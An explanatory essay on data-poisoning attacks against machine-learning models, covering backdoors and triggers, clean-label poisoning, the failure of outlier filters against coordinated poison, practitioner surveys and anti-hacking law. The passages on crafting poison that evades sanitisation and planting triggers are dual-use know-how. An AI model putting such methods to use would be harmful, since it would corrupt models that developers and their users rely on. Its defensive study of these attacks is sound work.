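# Why attacks on AI training data are hard to detect

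## What is an attack on training data, and how does it differ from breaking into a database?

Data poisoning means deliberately adding or altering training data so that the resulting artificial intelligence (AI) model misbehaves. Training data are the examples a model learns from, such as emails that people have marked as spam or legitimate, photographs labeled with what they show or, for the models behind chatbots, very large amounts of text. A collection of such examples is called a dataset, and a large collection of text is called a corpus. Attackers can gain some control over a model by controlling some of its examples. They don't necessarily have to break into a system to do this, because developers gather much of their data from places where anyone can publish.

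Attacks on training data are older than chatbots. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, dates the first poisoning attacks to 2006, against software that generated signatures for computer worms, and to 2008, against spam filters.

### How a few examples can change a model

A model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, its parameters. During training, an algorithm compares the model's outputs with the answers in the training data, measures the error with a formula called a loss function, and adjusts the parameters to make the error smaller. For *n* examples, each with an input *x* and a correct answer *y*, the algorithm usually tries to minimise the average loss:

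$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here *θ* stands for the parameters, *f* for the model and *ℓ* for the error on a single example. Every example contributes one term to the sum, and no term includes information about who supplied the example or why. Training therefore adjusts the parameters to fit a poisoned example in the same way as a legitimate one. The poisoned example's effect depends on how many other examples push the parameters in the opposite direction, which may be thousands for common inputs but almost none for rare ones.

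Suppose, as an invented example, that a dataset of 100,000 emails contains four that mention a certain small company, all legitimate. An attacker adds sixteen more that mention the company, each labeled "spam". Suppose also that the model is flexible enough to treat the company's name separately from the rest of a message. The standard loss for yes-or-no labels is −log *p* for each email labeled spam and −log(1 − *p*) for each one labeled legitimate, where *p* is the model's estimate of the probability that a message is spam. The total loss for the twenty emails that mention the company is −16 log *p* − 4 log(1 − *p*), which is smallest at *p* = 0.8. The filter will now treat the company's mail as probable spam, although the attacker's messages make up only about 0.016% of the dataset. Its overall accuracy hardly changes because so few messages mention the company. In a real model, many inputs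 share the same parameters, so the effect is messier and an attacker may need more or fewer examples.

*Attacking Artificial Intelligence*, a report for policymakers from Harvard's Belfer Center, traces the weakness to this dependence on data. In many applications, the dataset is the model's only source of knowledge, so there is nothing to check the examples against. If the dataset is wrong about Bob's face, the model will be wrong about it too.

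Developers train large language models in stages. In pretraining, the first and broadest stage, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large corpus, much of it from the internet. Nobody has to label this text, because the model's predictions are checked against the text itself. Fine-tuning is later training on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as good replies that people have written to sample questions. Vassilev and colleagues point out that poisoned data can enter at either stage. A pretraining corpus is so large and varied that an attacker has many places to insert material, and developers may also recruit large numbers of people to write or rate the examples for fine-tuning.

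### Tampering and contribution

An attacker can tamper with data that someone else already holds, usually after gaining unauthorised access. The Belfer Center gives the toy example of a face-recognition system that should admit Alice and reject Bob. If an attacker replaces some of the stored pictures of Alice with pictures of Bob, the system will learn to identify Bob as Alice and let him in.

In poisoning by contribution, the attacker doesn't alter stored data but supplies new data through a channel they are allowed to use, such as a public website or a service that accepts suspicious files from anyone, and waits for the developer to collect it. The Belfer Center treats attacks on the collection process as a reason for organisations to change how they think about data in general. Even if a developer uses sound equipment and stores everything securely, the data may still mislead because someone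 manipulated what was available to collect.

### What the attacker may want

Some attackers want to make a model worse overall. In a 2008 attack that Vassilev and colleagues describe, Nelson and colleagues created spam emails containing long runs of words common in legitimate mail. A spam filter trained on these emails began to reject legitimate mail too. This kind of damage is comparatively easy to see because it lowers the standard performance measures that developers already watch.

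Other attackers want to cause particular errors while the rest of the system keeps working. *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019), guidance for security reviews of AI products at Microsoft, gives the example of someone who submits an antivirus program as malware. A classifier that learns from the submission may then flag the program as malicious, and users lose its protection. The attack on the small company in the invented spam dataset is of this type. An overall accuracy score gives little sign of such attacks, and Vassilev and colleagues call them "notoriously challenging to defend against".

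A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model learns in training, and a trigger is the input that activates it. Gu and colleagues demonstrated a backdoor attack called BadNets in 2017. They added a small patch to some of the training images and changed their labels to a class they had chosen. The model learned to assign any image with the patch to that class. Other researchers have used sunglasses and earrings as triggers for face recognition. The attacker has to plant the examples and later present the trigger, and between those two steps the model can appear to work normally.

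### An intruder and a contributor compared

Someone who breaks into a database gains access that its owner has not allowed, perhaps with a stolen password or through a flaw in the software. The intruder then does things the owner's rules forbid, which defenders can look for. The logs may show a login at an odd hour or a query that reads the entire customer table. If the intruder alters a record, comparing it with last week's backup will reveal the change.

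An attacker who contributes training data uses the channel as intended. For example, an attacker might publish a page on a public website from which a developer collects text. The website's log shows that a user posted a page, and the developer's log shows that its crawler, the program that downloads pages, fetched it. Both entries are accurate and look like millions of others. There is also no earlier, innocent version of the page to compare it with.

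| | Database intrusion | Poisoning by contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Access gained | Entry to a system closed to the attacker | None beyond what other users have |
| Rule broken | The owner's access controls, and usually anti-hacking law | Perhaps a website's terms of use, perhaps none |
| Trace left in logs | Logins, queries or exports that do not fit the account | An ordinary upload, then an ordinary download |
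| Form of the record | A stolen record, or an altered one that differs from its backup | A new record in the correct format |
| Moment of harm | Often the theft or alteration itself | After training, when someone relies on a wrong output or presents the trigger |
| Who notices | Security staff, or people whose data turn up elsewhere | Users or others who bear the cost of bad outputs, if anyone |
| Repair | Close the hole, revoke access, restore the records | Find the examples, remove them, then retrain the model or return to an earlier version |

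A database administrator's experience is most misleading when it comes to repair. With a good backup, an administrator can restore altered records without rebuilding the database. But deleting a poisoned page from a dataset doesn't fix a model that has trained on it, because the page has already influenced the model's parameters. Marshall and colleagues tell engineers to work out how much of the data is affected, quarantine it and retrain. Vassilev and colleagues describe poison forensics, which traces misbehaviour in a finished model back to the training examples responsible. This technique helps only after somebody has noticed the misbehaviour and suspected an attack.

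The operator of a poisoned model may never suspect an attack. According to the Belfer Center, it is difficult and perhaps impossible to tell whether a model is under attack or "just doing a bad job", because researchers do not fully understand how deep neural networks, the most widely used models, arrive at their outputs. Investigators can sometimes identify poisoned examples, so the claim is too strong in general, but it does describe the position of an operator who has only a disappointing model and no particular reason to blame the data.

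### The oil-futures example

Marshall and colleagues give a hypothetical case that combines both columns of the table. A company trains a model on data about oil futures, which are contracts to buy or sell oil at a set price on a later date. It scrapes the data (downloads it automatically) from a well-known and trusted website. An attacker compromises the website by SQL injection, which involves entering database commands into, say, a search box. The site's software passes the commands to its database, which runs them. The attacker can now change the figures at will.

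For the provider, this is an intrusion, because an outsider has run commands on its database, and its logs may contain evidence of them. But the company that trains the model sends its scraper to the same address as the day before and gets numbers in the right columns and units. If the attacker made only moderate changes, the prices are plausible too. Encrypting the connection would not help, because encryption protects data in transit and the figures were false before they left the website. As Marshall and colleagues write, the model "has no notion that the data is tainted". The company had good reason to trust the site, which used to be accurate, and it has received no sign that this has changed.

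Something close to this may have happened. In *Threat Modeling for Adversarial ML* (2020), an episode of Microsoft's security podcast, Andrew Marshall described "a real situation that did happen" to a customer. The customer combined data feeds from several trading institutions, received them over a secure channel and kept updating its model as new figures arrived. An attacker broke into one of the providers through ordinary security flaws and contaminated its data. The provider's website stayed up, so the provider did not realise it was sending out bad figures, and the customer had no way of knowing either. By Marshall's account, the damage appeared only in decisions, such as drilling in the wrong place or betting on a rise in the market instead of a fall.

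The account deserves some caution. Marshall did not name the customer, and he introduced the commodity with "let's just say it was oil", so it may have been something else. He said nobody had settled who was responsible. It was also unclear whether the attacker was targeting the customer's model or knew it existed, and whether other buyers had trained on the same data without learning of the attack.

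The case also shows the limits of the contrast between poisoning and intrusion. The provider suffered a break-in and missed it, as victims of quiet break-ins often do. An intruder who copies a few records with a stolen but valid password may leave a log that looks normal, while a careless contributor who floods a website from hundreds of new accounts may be conspicuous. Tampering with training data in a developer's own storage is itself an intrusion. Marshall and colleagues liken targeted poisoning to a "trojaned host", a machine inside the network that an attacker secretly controls, from which corrupted data pass into the model. Access controls and logs are as useful against that as against any other break-in, but they do much less for a company whose supplier's data have been corrupted. Marshall and colleagues therefore advise engineers to assume that both the data and the data provider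 are compromised, and to ask in every security review how they would know.

### Microsoft's early claims

In February 2019, nine months before that guidance, Microsoft described the problem more boldly in a blog post, *Securing the future of AI and machine learning at Microsoft*. The post presents its claims as "early findings" and gives no measurements for them, so they are best read as hypotheses.

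One is that machine-learning models are largely unable to distinguish malicious input from "benign anomalous data", meaning unusual but harmless data, such as the prices from a day of genuine panic in the oil market. If this is about training alone, it is nearly true by construction, because nothing in the loss function above represents intent. That doesn't settle whether a person or a separate program could find the malicious examples. Vassilev and colleagues report that methods for cleaning datasets rely on the observation that poisoned examples typically differ from ordinary ones. These methods work better when the attacker controls a large share of the data and worse against stealthy attacks. Vassilev and colleagues also cite a result by Khaddaj and colleagues that backdoors are indistinguishable from naturally occurring features of the data unless the defender makes some further assumption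 about the attack.

Microsoft also wrote that attackers "don't need to compromise datasets when they are free to contribute to them", and that such attacks can go unnoticed while a model's performance "inexplicably degrades". Anyone can contribute to a truly open dataset, but an attack succeeds only if the developer collects the attacker's data, keeps them through any filtering and trains on enough of them to matter. Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning attacks difficult to mount in the real world, because the attacker needs some control over the training process. They also find that general degradation usually shows up in performance measures. Even then, an attack may go unnoticed, because an operator can see accuracy fall and blame a software fault or drift, a change over time in the data that a system receives.

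Microsoft's third claim is that, over time, "low-confidence malicious data becomes high-confidence trusted data" if the format stays correct and the number of malicious data points is "sufficiently high". The post does not specify how high the number must be, or whether it depends on the size of the dataset.

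## Why do companies and the law often fail to treat poisoning as an attack?

Security staff can investigate an attack only after an alert or a report from a person. In larger companies, most alerts are automatic. Computers, network equipment and antivirus software send records of their activity to a central program, called a security information and event management (SIEM) system, which compares them with rules describing known signs of attack. When a record matches a rule, an analyst reviews it and may open an incident, a formal investigation with someone in charge. Companies developed these rules from long experience of break-ins, and poisoning by contribution matches hardly any of them.

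### What makes a security team open an incident

A run of failed logins suggests that someone is guessing a password. Antivirus software raises an alert when a file resembles known malware or starts an unusual process. A large transfer from the customer database to an unfamiliar address suggests theft.

Someone who plants false text on a public forum does not trigger these alarms at the company that later trains on it, because the attacker never logs in to the company's systems, the text is not a program, and the data enter the company instead of leaving it.

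Better logging would help security analysts detect some attacks. *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020) calls machine-learning systems "illegible" to these analysts, who cannot see what happens inside them. It recommends that developers test attacks on their own systems, check that each one leaves a trace in the logs, and send those logs to the SIEM system. This works for attacks that leave a distinctive trace, but a planted web page may not leave one.

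Even after a correct alert, the team would face unfamiliar work. In a ransomware attack, where criminals encrypt a victim's files and demand payment, responders find the machines connected to the infected one and take any infected ones off the network. Kumar and colleagues point out that both steps are harder with a model, because other systems may depend on its outputs and fail in unexpected ways without it. They also list basic questions that investigators could not yet answer, such as whether to preserve the model file, the training data, users' queries or all three.

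### A fall in accuracy, from the dashboard to a closed ticket

Suppose an online shop uses a model to remove fake product reviews. The shop retrains the model every week, partly on reports from customers who flag reviews as fake, and its moderators check a sample of the model's decisions. After one retraining, the moderators agree with 91% of the decisions they check, down from 94%. The drop was caused by an attack in which a few sellers used ordinary customer accounts to flag honest reviews of their competitors' goods.

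The lower score appears on a dashboard that the machine-learning team watches. Nobody sends it to the security team, because a worse score does not count as a security event. The engineer on duty first suspects drift and compares this month's reviews with last month's. The shop has just started selling garden furniture, and the new reviews contain words that were rare in the model's training data. A check for drift will nearly always find some in a business that keeps changing.

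She then looks for a software bug and learns that, two days before the retraining, a colleague changed the code that removes emoji from reviews. That could explain it too. Finally, she checks for label noise by reading 200 of the customers' flags. She disagrees with 14, compared with 11 out of 200 the month before. Customers have always made mistakes, and a difference of three could easily be chance. She reverses the emoji change, adds some garden-furniture reviews to the training data and retrains. The score rises to 93%, and she closes the ticket.

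Her order of suspicion is reasonable. Suppose that one in every 100 such falls comes from an attack, so the odds of an attack are 1 to 99 before she looks at anything. Bayes' rule gives the odds after she has seen some evidence *E*:

$$\frac{P(\text{attack}\mid E)}{P(\text{innocent}\mid E)} = \frac{P(\text{attack})}{P(\text{innocent})} \times \frac{P(E\mid \text{attack})}{P(E\mid \text{innocent})}$$

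If three extra wrong flags are about as probable with an attack as without one, the last fraction is 1 and the odds stay at 1 to 99. Suppose she had noticed that most of the wrong flags concerned competitors of the same few sellers, a pattern 20 times as probable with an attack as without one. The odds would rise to 20 to 99, a probability of about 17%, which is surely enough to call security. But she would see the pattern only if she sorted the flags by seller, and she has no reason to do that while she is looking for drift, bugs and ordinary mistakes.

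Real cases are just as hard to classify. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022), a survey of practitioners, includes one respondent's account of "something kind of like a poisoning attack" on a malware detector. One family of malware had become so common in the data that the new model performed worse than the old one. The respondent blamed a badly configured filter, so this seems to have been an accident. Another respondent said that employees of a partner company, whose job was to label training data, felt threatened by automation and either stalled or sabotaged the work. A deliberate wrong label looks the same in a dataset as a careless one, so a company that didn't know about the employees' resentment would probably have treated the sabotage as label noise.

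### What practitioners have told researchers

Early studies found that organisations worried a good deal about poisoning but could do little about it. Kumar and colleagues, a Microsoft team that included Andrew Marshall, interviewed the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for security at each of 28 organisations. Ten organisations said poisoning was the attack that would hurt them most, more than chose any other attack. (The published answers add up to 29, although each organisation had one choice, so at least one count is wrong.) Kumar and colleagues suspect that many remembered Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users had taught to post offensive messages in 2016.

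Only five of the 28 organisations said they had working knowledge of attacks on machine learning. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer about tools, 22 lacked the right ones. A security analyst named targeted phishing and malware as the main threats and said that attacks on models looked "futuristic". Many analysts also assumed that the large companies behind popular machine-learning software had already made it resistant to such attacks. If anything, these organisations were probably better prepared than most, since the majority worked in fields such as cybersecurity, healthcare and finance, and none were start-ups.

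For *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning*, Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues (2021) interviewed 15 people at European start-ups with fewer than 200 employees. They asked the participants to draw their systems and then to say where an attacker might strike. The participants knew machine learning well, and most of those who gave their education had a doctorate. Yet many of them answered questions about training data by talking about break-ins. Asked about poisoning, one said that an attacker "would have to get through the Google cloud infrastructure", although the attacker could have supplied data as a user. Another took "backdoor" to mean malicious software packages.

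Four of the 15 participants said such attacks were the responsibility of others, such as clients or other teams, and seven doubted that attackers had the motive or the ability. One participant's company let people upload images. He knew that some might try to get around the rules, but the company had not seen much of it, so poisoning was "not really a concern". This reasoning is sound only if the company would have noticed such attempts. Several companies had people review data to improve its quality, which also makes an attacker's work harder, though they did not think of it as a security measure.

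Poisoning was the top worry in one study and easy to dismiss in the other, but the studies had different samples and asked different questions. Kumar and colleagues had people choose from a list of attacks, which shows what people fear once someone has described it to them. For their 2022 survey, Grosse and colleagues asked 139 practitioners an open question about their most pressing security challenges before mentioning any attack on machine learning. Only seven named poisoning. Far more named general concerns about data, such as leaks and the handling of sensitive records.

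In the same survey, 24 of 139 respondents (17.3%) said they had met a "circumvention" of their AI systems, but only two of their descriptions were clearly about poisoning. Six concerned data breaches, four concerned other ordinary security problems such as criminals using the company's computers to mine cryptocurrency, and nine were too vague to classify. Two out of 139 does not measure how often poisoning happens, because respondents volunteered for the survey and reported their own experience, which would leave out any attack they mistook for drift.

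Respondents who thought poisoning irrelevant to them most often said that no outsider could reach their training data. In a later study, *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 practitioners and looked at this belief more closely. They found that 71.6% said third parties could not access their training data. But 7.4% of this group took between half and three quarters of their data from public sources, and another 10% took more than that, so outsiders could tamper with the data before it was collected.

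The belief was more accurate for the 47% or so of the group who used no public data. For them, the main danger would be tampering or a dishonest supplier. Grosse and colleagues also note that most of the academic attacks they compared with practice assumed an attacker who could alter at least 10% of the data, which many companies would never allow. Some doubt about the research was therefore justified, but other attacks need to alter much less. Nearly half of all respondents also fine-tuned models that someone else had trained, and so took on whatever those models had learned from data the respondents never saw.

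Newer evidence is thin. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) describes practitioners' awareness as generally quite low, but it relies on earlier studies, including one from 2021. In *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 professionals, some of them recruited at a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity. People with education or work experience in security were more concerned about attacks on models, while a background in machine learning made no statistically significant difference. This fits the story of the online shop, where the engineer who sees the damage is not trained to suspect an attacker. But the evidence is weak, because Kakkad and colleagues ran six tests on 12 people, and neither security result would remain statistically significant after the usual correction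 for multiple tests.

Security vendors report much higher numbers from much larger samples. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *A Quarter of UK and US Firms Suffer Data Poisoning Attacks*, the compliance company IO polled 3,000 IT security leaders, and 26% said their organisation had suffered data poisoning. SC Media's *AI data poisoning prevalence examined* dates the survey to 2025. The 26% figure is about 18 times the 1.4% (two in 139) that Grosse and colleagues could identify from descriptions three years earlier.

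Attacks may have become more common as more companies adopted AI, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference. A respondent who ticks a box doesn't have to describe what happened. When Grosse and colleagues asked for descriptions, most of the incidents turned out to be something else or were too vague to judge. SC Media's summary uses the phrase "data poisoning intrusions", which suggests that the confusion Bieringer and colleagues found persists. The 26% figure is better evidence that security leaders now recognise the term than that a quarter of firms have confirmed an attack.

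Security professionals can recognise the term "poisoning" and still worry more about data leaving the company. Darktrace, a security vendor, surveyed more than 1,500 cybersecurity professionals for its *State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026). Darktrace's *The Attack Surface* reports that 61% named exposure of sensitive data as a top concern about AI, while 34% named risks to the integrity of models, such as poisoning.

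### Uncertainty over what counts as a vulnerability

In July 2022, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and a technology-policy program at Stanford brought together lawyers, officials, academics and industry security staff for a workshop on how far ordinary cybersecurity practice could cover AI. The resulting report, *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023), starts with a more basic question than the practitioner surveys do, which is what a security team should be looking for.

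Musser and colleagues define a vulnerability as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone to violate an explicit or implicit security policy. With a conventional flaw, people can usually agree on the policy. For example, outsiders shouldn't be able to read a customer table, so a bug that lets them is a vulnerability. It's less clear what policy a user breaks by writing something untrue on a website that anyone may edit. The developer might say that nobody should be able to change its model's behaviour on purpose, but the model works by learning from strangers' text. Musser and colleagues give a similar example from face recognition, where someone who wears sunglasses to avoid being recognised might be attacking the system or just using it in a way its designers should have expected.

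Security teams normally rely on software vendors to settle such questions, but with AI it may be unclear who the vendor is, because one company may have trained the original model and another fine-tuned it. The public catalogue of known software flaws, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, offered little guidance. As of September 2022, Musser and colleagues knew of only one entry about a flaw in a machine-learning model, and it concerned copying a spam filter, not poisoning. Flaws in models can also be short-lived, because a company that keeps retraining on new data may replace the faulty model before anyone investigates it.

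Many security teams also lack the knowledge of data science needed to detect some attacks, and Musser and colleagues warn against handing the work to an existing team without training or money. Some participants felt that flaws in AI attract more attention than ordinary ones, so a company may prefer not to look for them. A company that does find an attack rarely tells anyone. Participants from industry and government said they would benefit from regular exchanges, but no trusted forum existed where they could describe an incident in confidence. In the example of the online shop, another retailer might have recognised the trick with customer flags immediately if the two had been able to share information.

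Even so, the participants did not want a separate system for AI. They thought existing processes for handling vulnerabilities were broad enough if security staff and machine-learning researchers worked together to adapt them. That seems right for tampering, which those processes already fit well. For poisoning by contribution, a company would first have to decide which outside influence on its model it regards as a violation, then write that into a policy.

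### Poisoning under US anti-hacking law

The main federal law against hacking in the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), dates from 1986. Its access provisions make it illegal to obtain information from a computer without authorisation or by exceeding one's authorisation. A separate provision applies to anyone who knowingly transmits a program, information, code or command and thereby intentionally damages a "protected computer" without authorisation. Practically any machine connected to the internet is a protected computer. As Musser and colleagues explain, the Act defines damage as any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information. A person can therefore cause damage under the Act without breaking into a computer.

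*Van Buren v. United States* (2021) narrowed the access provisions. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took money to look up a license plate in a police database that he was allowed to use only for his job. The Supreme Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because that part of the database was open to him whatever his motive. Musser and colleagues read the decision to mean that terms of service that only forbid certain uses of information do not turn permitted access into unauthorised access. The Court did not decide whether a contract or policy alone could close off part of a system, or whether this requires a technical barrier such as a password.

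Courts have not fully clarified how the Act applies to AI, so the applications below are arguments from its wording and not settled law.

**Altering a stored dataset.** An outsider who uses a stolen password to open a company's dataset and change the labels has probably broken both parts of the Act, by entering without permission and by impairing the integrity of data. The case is harder against an insider, such as a worker paid to label images who enters wrong labels out of spite. The worker was allowed into the dataset, so after *Van Buren* an access charge would probably fail. A damage charge could still succeed if prosecutors showed that the errors were deliberate and that permission to enter labels did not include permission to falsify them.

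If an attacker poisons training data by editing a website that anyone may edit, the attacker's access is authorised, and breaking the site's rules about accuracy would probably not change that. The damage provision is also hard to apply. On the website's own computer, the edit changes data that the site has invited everyone to change. The developer's model may behave worse, but the attacker sent nothing to the developer's computer, since the developer's crawler collected the page. A prosecutor would have to argue that publishing the page amounted to transmitting it to the developer, that a worse model counts as damage, and that the attacker intended this damage. Intent may be especially hard to show if the attacker did not know who would train on the page.

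**Submitting false user feedback.** Here the attacker sends information directly to the developer, for example by rating a chatbot's bad answers as good. The access is lawful because the developer gave users the rating button. The argument for damage is stronger than with a public page, because the false ratings went straight into the developer's data and made the data less reliable. A defence lawyer would reply that the developer asked for opinions and authorised people to give them, and that this covers insincere opinions too. Someone who used thousands of automated accounts to get past technical limits would have a weaker defence, since those limits may mark where authorisation ended.

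### British and European law

Section 3 of Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 fits poisoning better in one respect, because it covers unauthorised acts intended to impair the "reliability" of data held in a computer. The act must still be unauthorised, but an English court has shown some flexibility about this. In *DPP v Lennon* (2006), a teenager had sent about five million emails to a former employer. The High Court held that someone who runs a mail server implicitly consents to receive email, but not email sent to disrupt the system. A prosecutor could make the same argument about false feedback. The comparison is imperfect, because a poisoner's messages do harm by their content rather than by their number, as Lennon's emails did.

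A European Union directive of 2013 requires member states to punish people who intentionally alter or damage computer data "without right". That wording clearly covers tampering, but it may not cover a new web page, because its author had every right to publish it.

The EU's AI Act addresses poisoning by placing duties on developers rather than attackers. Musser and colleagues quote the 2021 draft, which required technical safeguards for high-risk systems to include, where appropriate, measures against attempts to manipulate the training data. Both the draft and the final 2024 Act mention data poisoning by name. These duties have not yet begun. "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new starting dates for high-risk systems as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

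American developers have no general duty of this kind. Musser and colleagues found that most US companies faced no comprehensive cybersecurity law. The Federal Trade Commission has acted against many companies that failed to protect consumers' data, and it could plausibly treat exaggerated claims about a model's robustness as deceptive. But its authority over security can be disputed, and lawsuits over poor security almost never produce a clear ruling on liability. Enforcement has also focused on protecting personal data, so it is poorly suited to a poisoned model that leaks none. A company whose model has been poisoned may therefore feel little legal pressure to find out what happened.

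### Whether to create a new offence

The argument for reform is that the law punishes people more for how they tampered with the data than for the harm they did. If one person breaks into a dataset and plants a thousand false records, and another gets the same records into it through a public website, the resulting models may be equally bad, but only the person who broke in is easy to charge. A dedicated offence might deter the second person, and it would also make clear to companies that poisoning is a crime and not just a problem of poor data.

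Musser and colleagues accept that some attacks on AI may fall outside the CFAA, but they advise against a new law because they expect that existing laws already cover most malicious attacks. In one of their examples, stickers make a self-driving car misread a stop sign. If someone were hurt, prosecutors might struggle to use the CFAA, but they could probably charge the culprit with a form of endangerment. When an attack causes financial loss, prosecutors could often use the broader wire fraud law. Musser and colleagues also fear that an offence of "AI hacking" would be too broad. The CFAA has had this problem for years, and security researchers who tested systems in good faith long feared prosecution. In 2022 the Justice Department told its lawyers to decline such cases.

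Their reply is convincing for attackers who make money or injure someone, but less so for sabotage. Wire fraud requires a scheme to obtain money or property by deception, and a person who only wants a company's model to fail may not have one. So the law probably does have a gap, though a smaller one than the limits of the CFAA suggest.

Filling this gap in the law would be difficult. A law against putting misleading material where a model might learn from it could catch a satirist, a customer who leaves an unfair review, or an artist who alters her own pictures to spoil them for companies that train on them without permission. Requiring proof that the person intended serious harm to a particular system would protect most of these people, but it would also let off many poisoners, who can publish a page without knowing which developers will collect it. Even a well-drafted law would work only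 if a company noticed the poisoning, kept the records and could connect them to a person. The engineer at the online shop had already retrained the model and closed the ticket, and she never had a reason to call the security team or the police.

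## Can poisoned examples be told from ordinary ones by inspecting a dataset?

Suppose the engineer at the online shop had suspected an attack and searched the training data for it. She could read a few hundred customer flags herself, but not a few million. For large datasets, developers rely on software that scores each example by how suspicious it looks and removes the most suspicious ones before training, a practice known as data sanitisation. This works well against poison that looks strange, but it can also remove harmless examples that look strange and miss poison that an attacker has made to look ordinary.

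### Harmless data that look suspicious

A collection of pet photographs may contain a single picture of a hairless cat. Most measures of typicality will rank it among the oddest pictures in the set, even though it is valid and a model that never sees one like it will probably do badly on hairless cats. Carelessly mislabeled examples can look even more suspicious, and a filter that removes apparent mistakes may remove them along with deliberately mislabeled ones.

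In some fields, developers most need the unusual examples. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) studies models that separate malware from harmless programs. Both kinds of program keep changing, so a security company may use a drift detector, which picks out new files that don't resemble the training data. In the paper's setup, the company adds the most unusual files to its training set to keep the model from going out of date.

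Analysts can examine only some of these files closely. Most of the experiments let them examine 500, while one dataset has 6,212 new files for a single month. Yang and colleagues assume that the company labels every file it trains on correctly, but has too many files to notice subtle changes in each. An attacker can therefore take a harmless program, alter it slightly and upload it to a platform where security companies collect files. The company would be right to label the file harmless, and would have a reason to train on it because it is unusual.

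### Poison with correct labels

In clean-label poisoning, every example carries a label that a human checker would accept. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) pointed out in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* that early backdoor attacks instead relied on examples with wrong, often blatantly wrong, labels, which could reveal the attack to anyone who inspected the data.

Correct labels make a backdoor harder to plant. If an attacker adds a small patch to ordinary photographs of dogs and leaves the label "dog", the model can classify the pictures by the dogs in them, so training does little to link the patch to the label. Turner and colleagues therefore used images that looked plausible but whose main subject was hard for a model to classify. The patch became the easier clue, so the model came to rely on it.

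*Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) describes an attack that uses correctly labeled images to cause one chosen error, without a trigger. The attack relies on a model's internal representation of an image, the list of numbers the model computes from the image before producing its answer. Suppose the attacker wants a model to mistake a particular photograph of a fish for a dog. The attacker slightly changes a photograph of a dog until its internal representation is close to that of the fish photograph. A person still sees a dog in the altered picture, but a model that learns to classify it as a dog is likely to classify the fish as a dog too.

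One such image was enough in transfer learning, where a developer adapts someone else's trained model to a new task. When Shafahi and colleagues trained the whole network, they used about 50 images. *MetaPoison* (2020) extended clean-label attacks to networks trained from scratch.

People cannot reliably tell poisoned examples from ordinary ones by inspecting them. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, cite a study of 16 attacks in which 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of the poisoned images that had altered content but correct labels, a result close to guessing. Other kinds of data may contain nothing a reader could find. In subliminal learning, for example, a model picks up another model's traits from data that seem unrelated to those traits.

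### Removing outliers

Many sanitisation methods look for outliers, examples that lie far from the rest. The reasoning is that poison must differ from clean data in some way to change what the model learns. However, each poisoned example may differ by too little for a filter to detect.

Take a dataset with one measurement for each example, such as the length of a review. Rescale it so that the clean examples have an average of 0 and a standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, of 1. The developer discards everything more than three standard deviations from the average. An attacker adds poisoned examples equal to a fraction *e* of the clean ones and places them all at a distance *r*, just inside the cut-off. With *n* clean examples, the new average is:

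$$\frac{n \cdot 0 + en \cdot r}{n + en} = \frac{er}{1+e}$$

If *e* is 3% and *r* is almost 3, the poison moves the average by about 0.087 standard deviations. With 10,000 clean examples that follow a bell curve, the filter discards about 27 harmless ones and keeps all 300 poisoned ones. A developer who calculates the cut-off from the mixed data will do slightly worse, because the poison raises the standard deviation to about 1.11 and the upper cut-off to about 3.4. The attacker can then place poison further from the average without the filter flagging it.

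A shift of 0.087 in a single measurement is often harmless, but a spam filter may use thousands of measurements, such as how often each word appears. Suppose it uses 10,000 independent measurements, all rescaled in the same way. The typical distance of a clean example from the average is then the square root of 10,000, or 100. A poisoned example that is one standard deviation above average on every measurement is also at a distance of 100, and no single measurement looks odd. If such poison again equals 3% of the clean data, it shifts the average by only 0.029 on each measurement, but these shifts all point the same way and add up to a distance of 2.9.

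Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested five filters against attacks designed to evade them. The first filter discards examples far from the average of their class, and the second measures the same distance only along the line between the two classes' averages. The third discards examples far from their nearest neighbours, and the fourth discards those that do not fit the main patterns in the data. The fifth trains a model on the whole dataset and discards the examples the model fits badly.

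The filters stopped all the older attacks that Koh and colleagues tried, none of which had been designed to evade filters. But with poison equal to 3% of the clean data, the new attacks raised a spam classifier's error rate from 3% to 24% on Enron emails. On IMDB film reviews, the error rate of a classifier that separates favourable from unfavourable reviews rose from 12% to 29%.

The filters failed because they compare each example with data that already contain the poison. A poisoned example far from all clean data may still have close neighbours if the attacker has put other poisoned examples beside it. Likewise, a model trained on the whole dataset has learned from the poison and may fit it well. Some other filters, such as the one based on class averages, are hard to distort with a few added points. For those, Koh and colleagues searched for the most damaging examples that the filter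 would still accept. They conclude that outlier detection suits errors that arise independently, such as random sensor faults, but not coordinated poison.

In these experiments, the attacker knew the clean training data, the test data and the developer's training procedure, which few real attackers would. The attacks also aimed to make the classifier worse overall, so a developer with a trustworthy test set would notice something was wrong. Koh and colleagues tested only automatic filters, and they accept that some of the poisoned examples that passed might look odd to a human expert.

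### Spectral signatures

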